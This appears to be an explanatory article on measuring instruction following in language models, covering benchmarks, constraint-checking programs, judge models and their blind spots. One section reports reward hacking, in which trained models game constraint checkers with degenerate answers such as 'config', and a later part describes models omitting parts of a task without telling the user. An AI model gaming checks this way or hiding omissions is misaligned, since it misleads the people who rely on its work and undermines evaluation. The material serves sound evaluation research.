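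An average can hide changes as well as exaggerate them. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use long-term memories, includes a check with 50 paraphrased samples. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one type of error went from 36% to 34%, and GPT-5.2's rate on another stayed at 52%. The errors didn't depend on one particular wording, but similar rates don't show that the same samples failed both times.

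In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models sometimes got the original question right and a paraphrase wrong, but in many other cases they got the original wrong and a paraphrase right. Those cases weaken the common explanation that models fail on paraphrases because they memorised the benchmark's original questions. Memorisation would help with the original wording, so it can't explain why a model did better on a paraphrase.

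### Format and placement

Earlier work found that a prompt's spacing, separators and capitalisation could change some models' accuracy by up to 76 points, as Eliav (2026) notes in *Prompt Design at Scale*. Eliav asked five models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. The rules were laid out as Markdown (with headings and bullets), plain text, prose or a table, and were placed in either the user's message or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

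By 80 rules, almost no responses were perfect in any format, so the useful comparison is the share of individual rules each model followed. No model did reliably better with Markdown. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at five of the six rule counts, including by 4.8 points at 160 rules.

Placement mattered about as much as format. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's score by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B's by 5.1. The same change lowered Gemini Flash's score by 8.7 points and Qwen 27B's by 1.8, and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5's. A developer can't assume, without testing, that the placement that works best for one model will work best for another.

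The largest format effect was in Gemini Flash. With 40 rules, its compliance rate was 18.1 percentage points lower in prose than in plain text, while every other model's rate changed by no more than one point. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what seemed to be the model's internal check of the rules. Averaging over the five models would have made this failure look like a mild preference for plain text.

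### Eight ways to ask for a dimmer lamp

Zhu and colleagues varied the style of the request instead. They gave nine models 314 device tasks in eight styles, including direct, concise, polite, conversational and colloquial. In their example, the direct version is a request to set a bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%.

Direct wording had the highest average success rate. For GPT-5.6 Luna, its rate was 7 points higher than that of instructions generated from a fixed template. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the lamp looks old-fashioned, made little difference compared with ordinary conversational wording. This is compatible with the IFEval++ results for distractors, which were extra requirements, whereas a remark about the lamp gives the model nothing to do.

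Implicit requests caused by far the biggest drop. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 36.3 points lower with the implicit style than with the template. But the implicit version of the lamp request is "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer", and the scoring still used the original targets. A model that dims the lamp to 50% has arguably done what the user asked. Astra's accuracy on individual device settings fell by less, 22.8 points, so it often got part of the task right. The result is useful for measuring the effect of vague requests, but it isn't evidence that Astra misread an equivalent instruction.

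### Changing the order

The order of the steps can also change while the steps stay the same. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), an honours thesis at Emory University, used rephrased questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The model answered the questions in sequence in the linear version, while the prompt in the jumping version sent it back and forth between them.

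Across six open models, accuracy fell by up to 72% relative to the linear version. The models had to keep track of where to go next, though the questions were no harder. Ordering errors accounted for about 33% to 60% of the failures, and the rest can't all be attributed to the jumps.

Reicin then tried prompts that made the structure more explicit, with up to 300 questions at a time. One kind told the model to plan first, another gave it the full path through the questions, and a third had it write out the path itself. Reicin separately measured whether the model attempted all the required steps (coverage) and whether it carried them out correctly (accuracy).

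Structured prompts raised coverage from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy only from about 2% to 22%. This would have looked like a near-complete success on a test that only checked whether every answer slot was filled. Models also did about 17% better when they generated the path themselves than when the prompt gave them the correct path in the same format.

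## Checking structure by program

A program can check six of the seven requirements in the incident report. For each one, the tester has to decide where in the text to look, what to extract and what to compare it with. Three of the checks might look like this in pseudocode:

```
SECTIONS = ["Summary", "Timeline", "Cause", "Impact", "Actions"]
ERROR = "PoolError: 40 of 40 connections in use, gave up after 30 s"

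sections_in_order(report):
    found = headings in report that are also in SECTIONS
    return found == names in SECTIONS that are also in found

three_actions(report):
    items = list items under the heading "Actions"
    return number of items == 3

error_quoted(report):
    return report contains ERROR
```

`sections_in_order` lists the section headings in the order they appear and compares that list with the same headings in the requested order. A report with no headings passes, because two empty lists are equal, so the tester needs a separate check that all five sections are present. `three_actions` looks for bullet points, so it fails a good report that puts the actions in a table. `error_quoted` fails if the model breaks the error message across two lines.

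A program can check a word limit in the same way, by counting the words and comparing the total with the limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the explicit length limits, counts, required strings and formatting rules from a prompt and turns them into code. A judge model assesses requirements about meaning.

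### A useless report that passes

This report passes all six program checks:

```
Summary
  There was an outage.
Timeline
  The outage began and later ended.
Cause
  PoolError: 40 of 40 connections in use, gave up after 30 s
Impact
  Some users may have been affected.
Actions
  - Discuss retries (Dana Okafor, 12 March)
  - Discuss the connection limit (Tomasz Zielinski, 14 March)
  - Discuss alerts (Mei Lin, 20 March)
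```

The instructions in the notes are to switch off the retries, raise the limit to 120 and add an alert at 80%. In the output, three people only have to discuss these changes. The tester could also search for "120" and "80%", but "Discuss whether to raise the limit to 120" would pass that search too. A minimum length would just lead to more filler.

Some testers also check whether the response is usable overall. In *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred language models, a response gets zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it satisfies. This rule excludes gibberish but not the report above, which is in coherent English.

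### What counts as a word or a sentence

An error message can have 12 words if the program splits the text at spaces, and 9 if it ignores numbers. A report full of numbers could pass a 200-word limit under one count and fail under the other.

Sentences are harder for a program to count. "The pool filled at 3.15 p.m. and Dr. Lin restarted the service." is one sentence, but a program that splits the text at every full stop counts five. Splitting only at full stops followed by a space or the end of the text gives three, and also requiring a capital letter after the space gives two.

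Zhou and colleagues avoided some of this in IFEval by putting the program's definition into the prompt. For example, when they wanted a certain number of paragraphs, they told the model to separate them with a line of three asterisks. This makes the count reliable, but few people who ask for three paragraphs want asterisks between them.

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the result depended on what counted as a word. The last word of each sentence in a poem had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program failed the poem, though the user might have accepted it.

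A checker can also reject ordinary answers for reasons that have little to do with the request. One existing check for nested bullet points fails any response with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a single bolded word makes a response fail. Xu and colleagues left that constraint out. When they updated their other checkers to the latest published code, the reference answers for three tasks stopped passing.

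### Strict and loose checking

The loose check in IFEval ignores bold marks and an extra first or last line. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives a typical case in which a model writes "Sure, here is the answer:" before correctly formatted JSON. This response fails the strict check but passes the loose one. A person can skip the opening line, but software that expects only JSON will probably stop with an error. The strict score is therefore more useful when the output goes straight into another program.

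The choice between strict and loose checking can matter as much as the difference between two models. Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval. Loose checking raised the share of prompts on which a model met every requirement by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3.5 27B was slightly ahead of Qwen3.6 27B under strict checking (44.0% against 43.3%) and slightly behind under loose checking (44.7% against 45.7%). With only 300 prompts, neither difference is good evidence that one model is better than the other.

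Requiring an exact match is stricter still. For *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) tested 256 models on 14 October 2025 with 20 short prompts, each with one expected answer. Overall, 43.7% of the answers passed. One Qwen reasoning model passed all 20 prompts, and ten models passed none.

Some of those failures may come from the test. One prompt asked for a list of words "as JSON array only", and the expected answer was `["algorithm","dog","sky"]`. The same array with a space after each comma is equally valid JSON, and the prompt didn't mention spaces. Yet Young and colleagues list leaving out spaces among the formatting requirements that models failed to meet. They also describe a checker that tolerates such variations, so it is hard to know how many correct answers were marked wrong. They report two different pass rates for this prompt, 5.5% and 14.8%.

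Another prompt was "Output exactly: '10007'", and only 66.4% of models passed. A model that kept the quotation marks around the number would fail an exact match, although the prompt doesn't make clear whether they are part of the answer.

### Valid JSON with the wrong values

Suppose the engineer wants the actions as JSON so that another program can create a ticket for each one. The tester can write a schema, a description of which fields the JSON must have and what type of value belongs in each. The schema might require exactly three actions, each with a text field for the action, a text field for the owner, and a date. This entry would be valid:

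```
{"action": "Discuss retries", "owner": "the team", "date": "2026-03-12"}
```

The action is softened and the owner is generic, but both are text, which is all the schema requires. A tighter schema that allowed only the three names in the notes would rule out "the team", but it would still accept Mei Lin as the owner of Dana Okafor's action. To catch that swap, the tester has to compare the values with the notes.

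Simpler checks guarantee even less. The JSON instruction in IFEval only requires the whole output to be in JSON format, so an empty pair of braces satisfies it.

Developers can also use constrained decoding to force the output to fit a schema. A language model writes one token at a time, selecting each from a list of possible tokens with a probability for each. Before each selection, the software removes every token that would break the required grammar. If the grammar requires a quotation mark next, the model can't write "Sure" instead.

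If the software works correctly and the model finishes its answer, the output will fit the grammar. If the model reaches its length limit first, the JSON may be incomplete. The procedure does not ensure that the values are true or faithful to the notes.

Constrained decoding can encourage a model to substitute generic text for missing information. If the schema requires text in the impact field but the notes have no figures for impact, the model can't omit the field and may write "minimal disruption". A schema that permits an explicit "not in the notes" lets the model disclose the gap.

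When software guarantees the output's format, a perfect format score is not evidence that the model followed the formatting instruction.

### Newer constraints: IFBench

High scores on IFEval might partly reflect practice on its 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints, so they do well on familiar types but not on new ones. They therefore built IFBench with 58 new types. For example, a keyword must appear in an exact position, or consecutive words can't start with the same letter. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints can seem contrived.

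The company Artificial Analysis runs IFBench on new models. It asks each of 294 questions five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 was first on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%.

Different models lead on most other tests. In May, Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, published scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

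Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from that index because it no longer separated frontier models well enough. The May scores still differed a lot between companies, so the benchmark may be more useful for comparing model families than for tracking progress among the best models.

### ComplexIF

IFBench prompts are mostly single requests. In ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, the user adds constraints at different points in a conversation, and the model's last response must satisfy all of them.

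The benchmark has two parts. The verifiable split has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints from IFBench, and programs check every constraint. The rubric split has 1,471 tasks with a median of six yes-or-no questions each, such as whether the response keeps to a persona. Programs answer about a fifth of these questions, and three judge models answer the rest.

| Model | Verifiable: constraints met | Verifiable: tasks passed | Rubric: items met | Rubric: tasks passed |
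|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 48.4% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 31.5% | 94.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.7% | 28.8% | 91.1% | 64.0% |
| Average of 14 models | 37.5% | 25.1% | 90.6% | 64.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest model on the verifiable split, 17 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. On the rubric split, Opus was first, 3.6 points ahead of Gemini. In one rubric task, a system prompt limited the model's knowledge to early 2023 and required it to acknowledge this limit if the user asked about anything later. Gemini kept the right tone and included the required emoji, but confidently described the trends of June 2024, an error that a program could not easily have caught.

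Opus's lead is less secure than Gemini's. Opus wrote the rubric tasks, and Xu and colleagues kept only those it solved in at least one of eight attempts. Opus was also one of the three judges, although it came first under the other two as well. Gemini was not used to build or filter either split.

The rubric items describe ordinary requests, while many IFBench constraints are deliberately awkward, so the much higher scores on the rubric split don't show that models are generally better with meaning than with form. Even within the verifiable split, models met 53.1% of the constraints in IFBench's "format" group and only 19.7% of those in its "sentence" group. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the constraints.

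Combining constraints lowered the scores further. The average pass rate was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Individual constraints didn't become harder to meet, so the drop came from having to meet several at once. Failures clustered in the same tasks, which made the drop slightly smaller.

Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the verifiable split from 22.3% to 37.6%, which is higher than Opus's score. In the main results, most of the open models ran with reasoning off and the proprietary ones ran with it on, so the table understates what the open models can do.

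The hardest constraint was to write a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models never managed it in 369 attempts. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed four and two of their 31 tasks. A correct story can therefore get past the program, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the constraint is very hard. Some of the failures may still come from how the program splits sentences, since it could take the period in "Dr." for the end of a sentence and lose the sequence. Removing the A-to-Z tasks raised the models' overall scores by at most one point.

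### Training a model to pass the checks

Developers also use these programs to train models, through a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one by the share of constraints it meets, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The program gives no credit for answering the question, so the model can earn the same reward by dropping the difficult part of the task. For example, a one-word answer always passes a check that limits how often a word is repeated. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a higher score without doing more of what the score is supposed to measure.

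In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues first looked for the problem in existing models by giving them IFBench requests with and without the added constraint. A program checked whether each response met the constraint, and three judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to the request alone got a quality rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but was rated 2.00. Across the frontier models in the study, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. A leaderboard that counts only met constraints, such as IFBench's, can't show this.

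This comparison doesn't prove that training caused the problem, because some constraints make a good answer harder to write. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared versions of the open OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. But that training included other tasks, so they also trained five model set-ups themselves, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only rewards from constraint checkers, and answer quality fell in all five.

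They don't report what share of responses gamed the checker. Among the trained model's responses that passed, the average rating fell by 2.05 points where the original model had failed and by 1.26 points where it had also passed.

One prompt in the second group asked for an explanation of a piece of code, with no word repeated more than five times. The original model wrote a sensible explanation that already met the constraint. After training, its whole answer was "config".

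### Correcting the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the response. Then

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ p(*c* | *y*, *x*) · p(*y* | *x*)

The program's score stands in for p(*c* | *y*, *x*), the probability that the response meets the constraints. The usual reward leaves out the other factor, p(*y* | *x*), which is the probability of the response given the request alone. For example, the response "config" meets the constraint but is a very unlikely answer to a request to explain some code.

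When Yoon and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of rewarding likely responses too, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their correction, called CALIF, rewards likelihood only within limits. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The software then calculates each answer's average per-token likelihood given the request alone. These two values usually form the lower and upper limits.

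| Likelihood of a new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | The program's score |
| Between the limits | The program's score, plus 0.1 if the response meets at least one constraint |
| Above the upper limit | Zero |

On IFBench, the averages for the five set-ups were:

| | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Program's score only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
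| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved the quality of the answers but kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the lost gain was probably worth little, since it included answers like "config". A more familiar remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left a gain of only 0.78 percentage points, compared with 6.56 for CALIF.

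The quality ratings come from a judge model whose instructions mention depth and creativity, so they may be too low for short answers. But CALIF also did better on three other benchmarks that check a wider range of requirements. It beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the program's score alone did so in 14.

Another option is to add a judge model to the reward. In *VerIF* (2025), a model trained with both program checks and a judge scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 74.7% for one trained with program checks alone. The judge helped even though programs do all the scoring on IFEval. Weng and colleagues combined program checks with two kinds of judge score, one for individual requirements and one for the response as a whole. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score from 29.4% to 35.9% and its score on a creative writing benchmark from 59.4 to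 79.8.

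## Checking meaning with judge models

A program that searches an incident report for "switch off automatic retries" will fail a good report that contains "disable automatic retries" instead. Tone and relevance are also hard to check by searching for words. If an engineer asks for a summary that blames nobody, a program can search for names, but it will miss "someone should have noticed the alert", which blames a person without naming one.

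Checking these requirements means reading each output, and when there are thousands, a judge model usually does the reading. It receives the request, the output and a question about them, and returns a verdict.

### Four ways to set up a judge

The table shows what a judge that made no mistakes might return for the report whose first action was softened to "Consider reviewing retry behaviour".

| Set-up | Question for the judge | Result |
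|---|---|---|
| Overall score | How good is this report, from 1 to 5? | Perhaps 4 |
| Yes/no questions | Is each action the one in the notes? (and six more) | 6 of 7 |
| All-or-nothing rubric | The same seven questions | Fail |
| Comparison | Which of these two reports follows the request better? | Loses to the sound report |

An overall score takes the least work, but it can hide a missed requirement, as it did in Peng's experiment. *InFoBench* (2024) checks individual requirements with yes/no questions and reports the share answered "yes", which it calls the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. *AdvancedIF* (2025) uses all-or-nothing rubrics, and its developers also trained a separate model to check answers against them.

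All-or-nothing scoring magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, independently of one another, it will fail about a third of perfect answers on a rubric with 20 criteria (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

Asking a judge model to compare two reports has a different weakness, because the winning report can still be unusable. But the judge can measure each report against the other, which helps when a report lacks detail rather than being wrong.

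### Most requirements are met, so "yes" is usually right

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on individual requirements in *MCJudgeBench*. They told each judge to assess every requirement separately as "yes", "partial" or "no", and not to reward fluent writing if a requirement was violated. Human annotators had already labelled 555 of the same 653 requirements "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no".

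Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label 85.8% of the time, more than any other judge. But a judge that answered "yes" to everything would have agreed 85.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed less often than that, at 80.9% with reasoning and 77.5% without.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.31 on this measure, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.64. So the judges did detect failures, but much less reliably than the 85.8% suggests.

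The judges had the most trouble with "partial" cases, which most of them labelled "yes" more often than "partial". Softened instructions often fall into this category, since a report that tells Dana Okafor to "consider reviewing retry behaviour" does have an action about retries. A stricter question, such as "Does the first action require Dana to switch off automatic retries?", leaves less room for a generous reading.

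Judges can also give different verdicts on the same question. When Lee and colleagues asked the same questions five times with random variation in word choice switched on, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave more than one verdict on 14.7% of the requirements, compared with 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Repeating the question reveals this instability, but not errors that a judge makes every time.

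### A judge and a program on the same answers

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to prompts with up to ten compatible requirements that a program can check. The study compared the program's verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), prompted as a judge without worked examples. The table shows the share of outputs that passed every requirement.

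| Requirements per prompt | Program | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten requirements, the program failed 78.7% of outputs, and the judge passed about three times as many as the program did. Even if the judge passed every output that the program passed, its other passes, which make up 44.4% of all outputs, must be ones the program failed. The judge therefore passed at least 56% of the outputs that the program failed.

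The same calculation for five requirements gives at least 57%, so the judge may have been about equally lenient in both cases. Scores fall as requirements are added, so there were more bad outputs that the judge could wrongly pass.

The test covered requirements such as length, keywords, letter case and punctuation, which programs check well. The result is a good reason not to use a judge model for such requirements, but it is weak evidence about how well GPT-4o would assess tone. Newer judges may be better at both.

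### What the judge needs to see

A judge model can miss failures because it has too much text to search. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether sections of model-written documents met particular requirements, such as explaining the origins of a tournament. People marked 78 of 305 cases as failures. When the judge, Gemma-4-31B, received the original request and the whole document, it passed 68 of those 78. When it received one requirement, a short description of the section and only the text the requirement applied to, it passed 45.

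That is better, but it still missed more than half of the failures. Narrowing the text also made some judges too strict. Qwen2.5-32B passed 29 failures, down from 74, but wrongly failed 96 of the 227 sound cases, up from 22.

A judge can also miss an error when it isn't given enough context. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The system looked up three passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

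Paying for a stronger judge didn't make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one set of claims with source documents, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source reached 0.775. A judge checking the incident report therefore needs the engineer's notes as well as the request.

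Feedback from a judge model that lacks some or all of the instructions can make outputs worse. In one experiment with IFEval prompts, a model revised its answers using reports from a judge that had not been given the instructions, and the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any report raised the share from 84% to 87%. The share fell nearly as much when the judge was given the user's request but not the constraints, which can happen when a developer puts the constraints in a system prompt.

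### Missing facts in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judge models notice when something is missing. It studies AI scribes, which turn a conversation between a clinician and a patient into a clinical note.

The researchers couldn't use clinicians' notes as the answer key because all 98 that they audited differed from the conversation in at least one important way. They extracted a list of facts from each transcript, had other models audit the list, and corrected the note to match it. They then made copies with one error each. Their main evaluation used 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 intact notes.

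The eight basic judge designs covered every combination of three choices. In some designs, the judge checked only whether the note's contents were supported, while in others it also checked whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 0.50. The eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

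In real use there is no intact version of the note to compare against, so they also measured how often each judge flagged a note on its own. The table shows three of the basic designs and two methods that list the facts first.

| Judge | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omission | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
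| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each separately | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt, with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The second judge flagged far more omissions than the first but also flagged nearly a third of the intact notes. Asking about completeness had mostly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not anything was missing.

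Fox and colleagues also tested three versions of a judge prompt they were already using in production. The original version included the line "omissions are NOT errors".

| Wording | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with omissions excluded | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Exclusion deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions added | 25.6% | 12.1% |

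Deleting the exclusion didn't help, perhaps because the rest of the prompt still directed the judge to what the note contained. Explicitly asking the judge to look for omissions nearly doubled detection compared with only deleting the exclusion, and it didn't produce more false alarms. The judge still missed about three quarters of the flawed notes.

Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to what the judge can see. An invented allergy appears in the note, so the judge can compare it with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no text to check. A list of facts solves part of this problem by giving the judge a specific question, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

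The list of facts alone accounted for only part of the improvement. In a smaller test on held-out notes, the plain judge scored 0.570 on omission pairs. Adding the list to its prompt but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786.

How the tester combines those verdicts also matters, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. On the held-out notes, flagging any note with a critical fact missing caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

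Checking the listed facts doesn't catch invented statements, because they don't remove anything from the list. This explains the low 0.661 in the table, and it means a tester who uses this method needs a second check for additions.

None of the practical methods worked well when a fact was removed from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere. The rule for critical facts caught none of 57 such cases. The same problem could occur in the incident report if Tomasz Zielinski's name were missing from the Actions section but appeared in the Timeline. If a judge were asked whether the report names him, it would correctly answer yes, so the question has to specify the section.

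Most of these results come from one family of judge models, and the basic designs did not let the models reason. Allowing reasoning raised the plain judge's score on held-out omission pairs from 0.570 to 0.670. A judge from the Gemini family also did much better on additions than on omissions. The errors in these tests were planted. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the two listing methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared. Real notes omit many small details, so a threshold set on clean test notes doesn't transfer to them.

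An instruction-fidelity test has an advantage over this clinical task because much of the list already exists. The five sections are in the request, and the three actions are in the notes.

### Short answers that still look good

Omissions are less obvious when a model obeys a small constraint by writing a much less thorough answer. *One Token Away from Collapse* found this with bans on punctuation and common words, and also tested whether a judge model would detect it.

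The experiment used 40 prompts asking for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. Each prompt appeared with no constraint and with each of eight bans, including bans on commas, lists, the word "the", and commas and colons together. Under the comma ban, the average answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 685 tokens to 297.

GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately, the bans lowered quality by an average of 3.5%. When it compared the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, separate scoring showed no loss, while the side-by-side comparison showed a loss of 12.9%.

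The two percentages measure slightly different things. The separate score averages informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the comparison figure covers only comprehensiveness. A short answer can be very clear, which would keep its average up. The judge may also have favoured the longer answer partly for its length. But much of the gap plausibly arises because the judge had no other answer to compare with when scoring each one separately, and a short, accurate answer gives little indication of what a fuller one would have contained.

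The side-by-side tests also covered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, and all three gave less comprehensive answers. The 3.5% and 23.4% figures are for Llama only. The tested models are older and mostly small, so current ones may shrink their answers less.

The bans didn't require short answers. In a follow-up with ten prompts and two bans, Llama's answers were 49% of their usual length when it had to obey the ban from the start, but 96% when it first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to comply.

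A tester can look for this effect by generating an answer with and without the constraint and asking a judge to compare them.

### Measuring the judge's own errors

For the incident report, a careful tester would list the requirements from the request and the notes before reading any output, because a well-written report can influence what the tester thinks to look for. The tester then asks the judge one question per requirement and includes the relevant section and notes.

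The tester can measure how often the judge misses omissions by creating them deliberately. For example, the tester can take 50 reports that people have confirmed are complete, delete one required part from each, and mix the edited reports with intact copies. The judge's miss rate is the share of deletions it fails to notice, and its false-alarm rate is the share of present parts it reports as missing.

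The tester should check the deletions too. Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from 126 notes, but only 71 passed their review. Most of the others still contained the fact in some form or no longer read naturally.

Omissions planted to test the judge may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. People therefore need to label a random sample of real outputs, including some that the judge passed. If they review only the outputs the judge flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses. At least two people should label some of the same outputs, because a requirement they often disagree on may need clearer wording.

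If a model leaves out 200 of 1,000 required parts, the true omission rate is 20%, but the measured rate depends on the judge.

| Judge | Missing parts flagged | Present parts flagged | Measured omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| Misses 30% | 140 | 0 | 14% |
| Misses 30%, 5% false alarms | 140 | 40 | 18% |
| Misses 30%, 7.5% false alarms | 140 | 60 | 20% |

The last judge gets the rate right by accident, because it overlooks 60 missing parts and wrongly reports 60 others as missing. A developer who used its verdicts to repair the reports would often add parts that were already there and leave real omissions unfixed.

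If *d* is the true omission rate, *r* the measured rate, *s* the share of omissions that the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

*r* = *s* · *d* + *f* · (1 − *d*)

and therefore

*d* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the third judge, this gives (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for a model's measured accuracy.

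The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *s* and *f*. If the judge misses 15 of 50 planted omissions, its miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. With no false alarms, the true rate behind a measured 14% could then be from about 17% to 25%. Using the same estimates for a second model assumes the judge errs at the same rate on that model's outputs.

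*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together. The best of the three production prompts for clinical notes flagged 25.6% of notes with an omission (*s*) and 12.1% of intact notes (*f*), a difference of 13.5 points. The correction divides by this difference, 0.135, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes more than seven points in the corrected rate.

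Results from a judge that rarely flags anything are just as hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-service-style transaction agents, gives the example of a judge that catches about 20% of defects and reports a defect rate of 10%. If it raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 50%. If it reports no defects, the same calculation gives a true rate of zero, but a judge this weak could easily have missed the few defects in a small sample.

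## Silent omission: counting the parts that are missing

Suppose an engineer asks for a list of the last 20 outages with a one-line cause for each, and the model returns a neat list that ends at outage 12. Every line is correct, so the engineer will notice the missing eight only by counting.

Coverage is the share of the requested parts that appear in the output, whether or not they are correct:

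coverage = parts present / parts requested

Here it is 12/20, or 60%. The table compares this answer with three others.

| Failure | What the model returns | Coverage | Correct entries | Missing without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A list without outages 7 and 13 | 90% | 90% | 2 |
| Wrong execution | All 20 outages, two with the wrong cause | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Early stopping | Outages 1 to 12 | 60% | 60% | 8 |
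| Announced omission | Outages 1 to 12 and a note that eight are still to come | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If each outage counts as one requirement, the share of correct entries is the requirement-level score. A missing entry lowers that score as much as a wrong one, although the two need different repairs. Coverage distinguishes them, but it can't replace a check for correctness. In Reicin's quiz experiment, the models attempted about 90% of the steps and got only 22% right.

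An engineer who is told that eight outages were left out can ask for them, but one who isn't told may pass on the 12 as the complete list. The notice itself can be false, for example if the model writes that the notes end at outage 12 when they cover all 20. Testers who record whether the model disclosed an omission should therefore also check that the disclosure is true.
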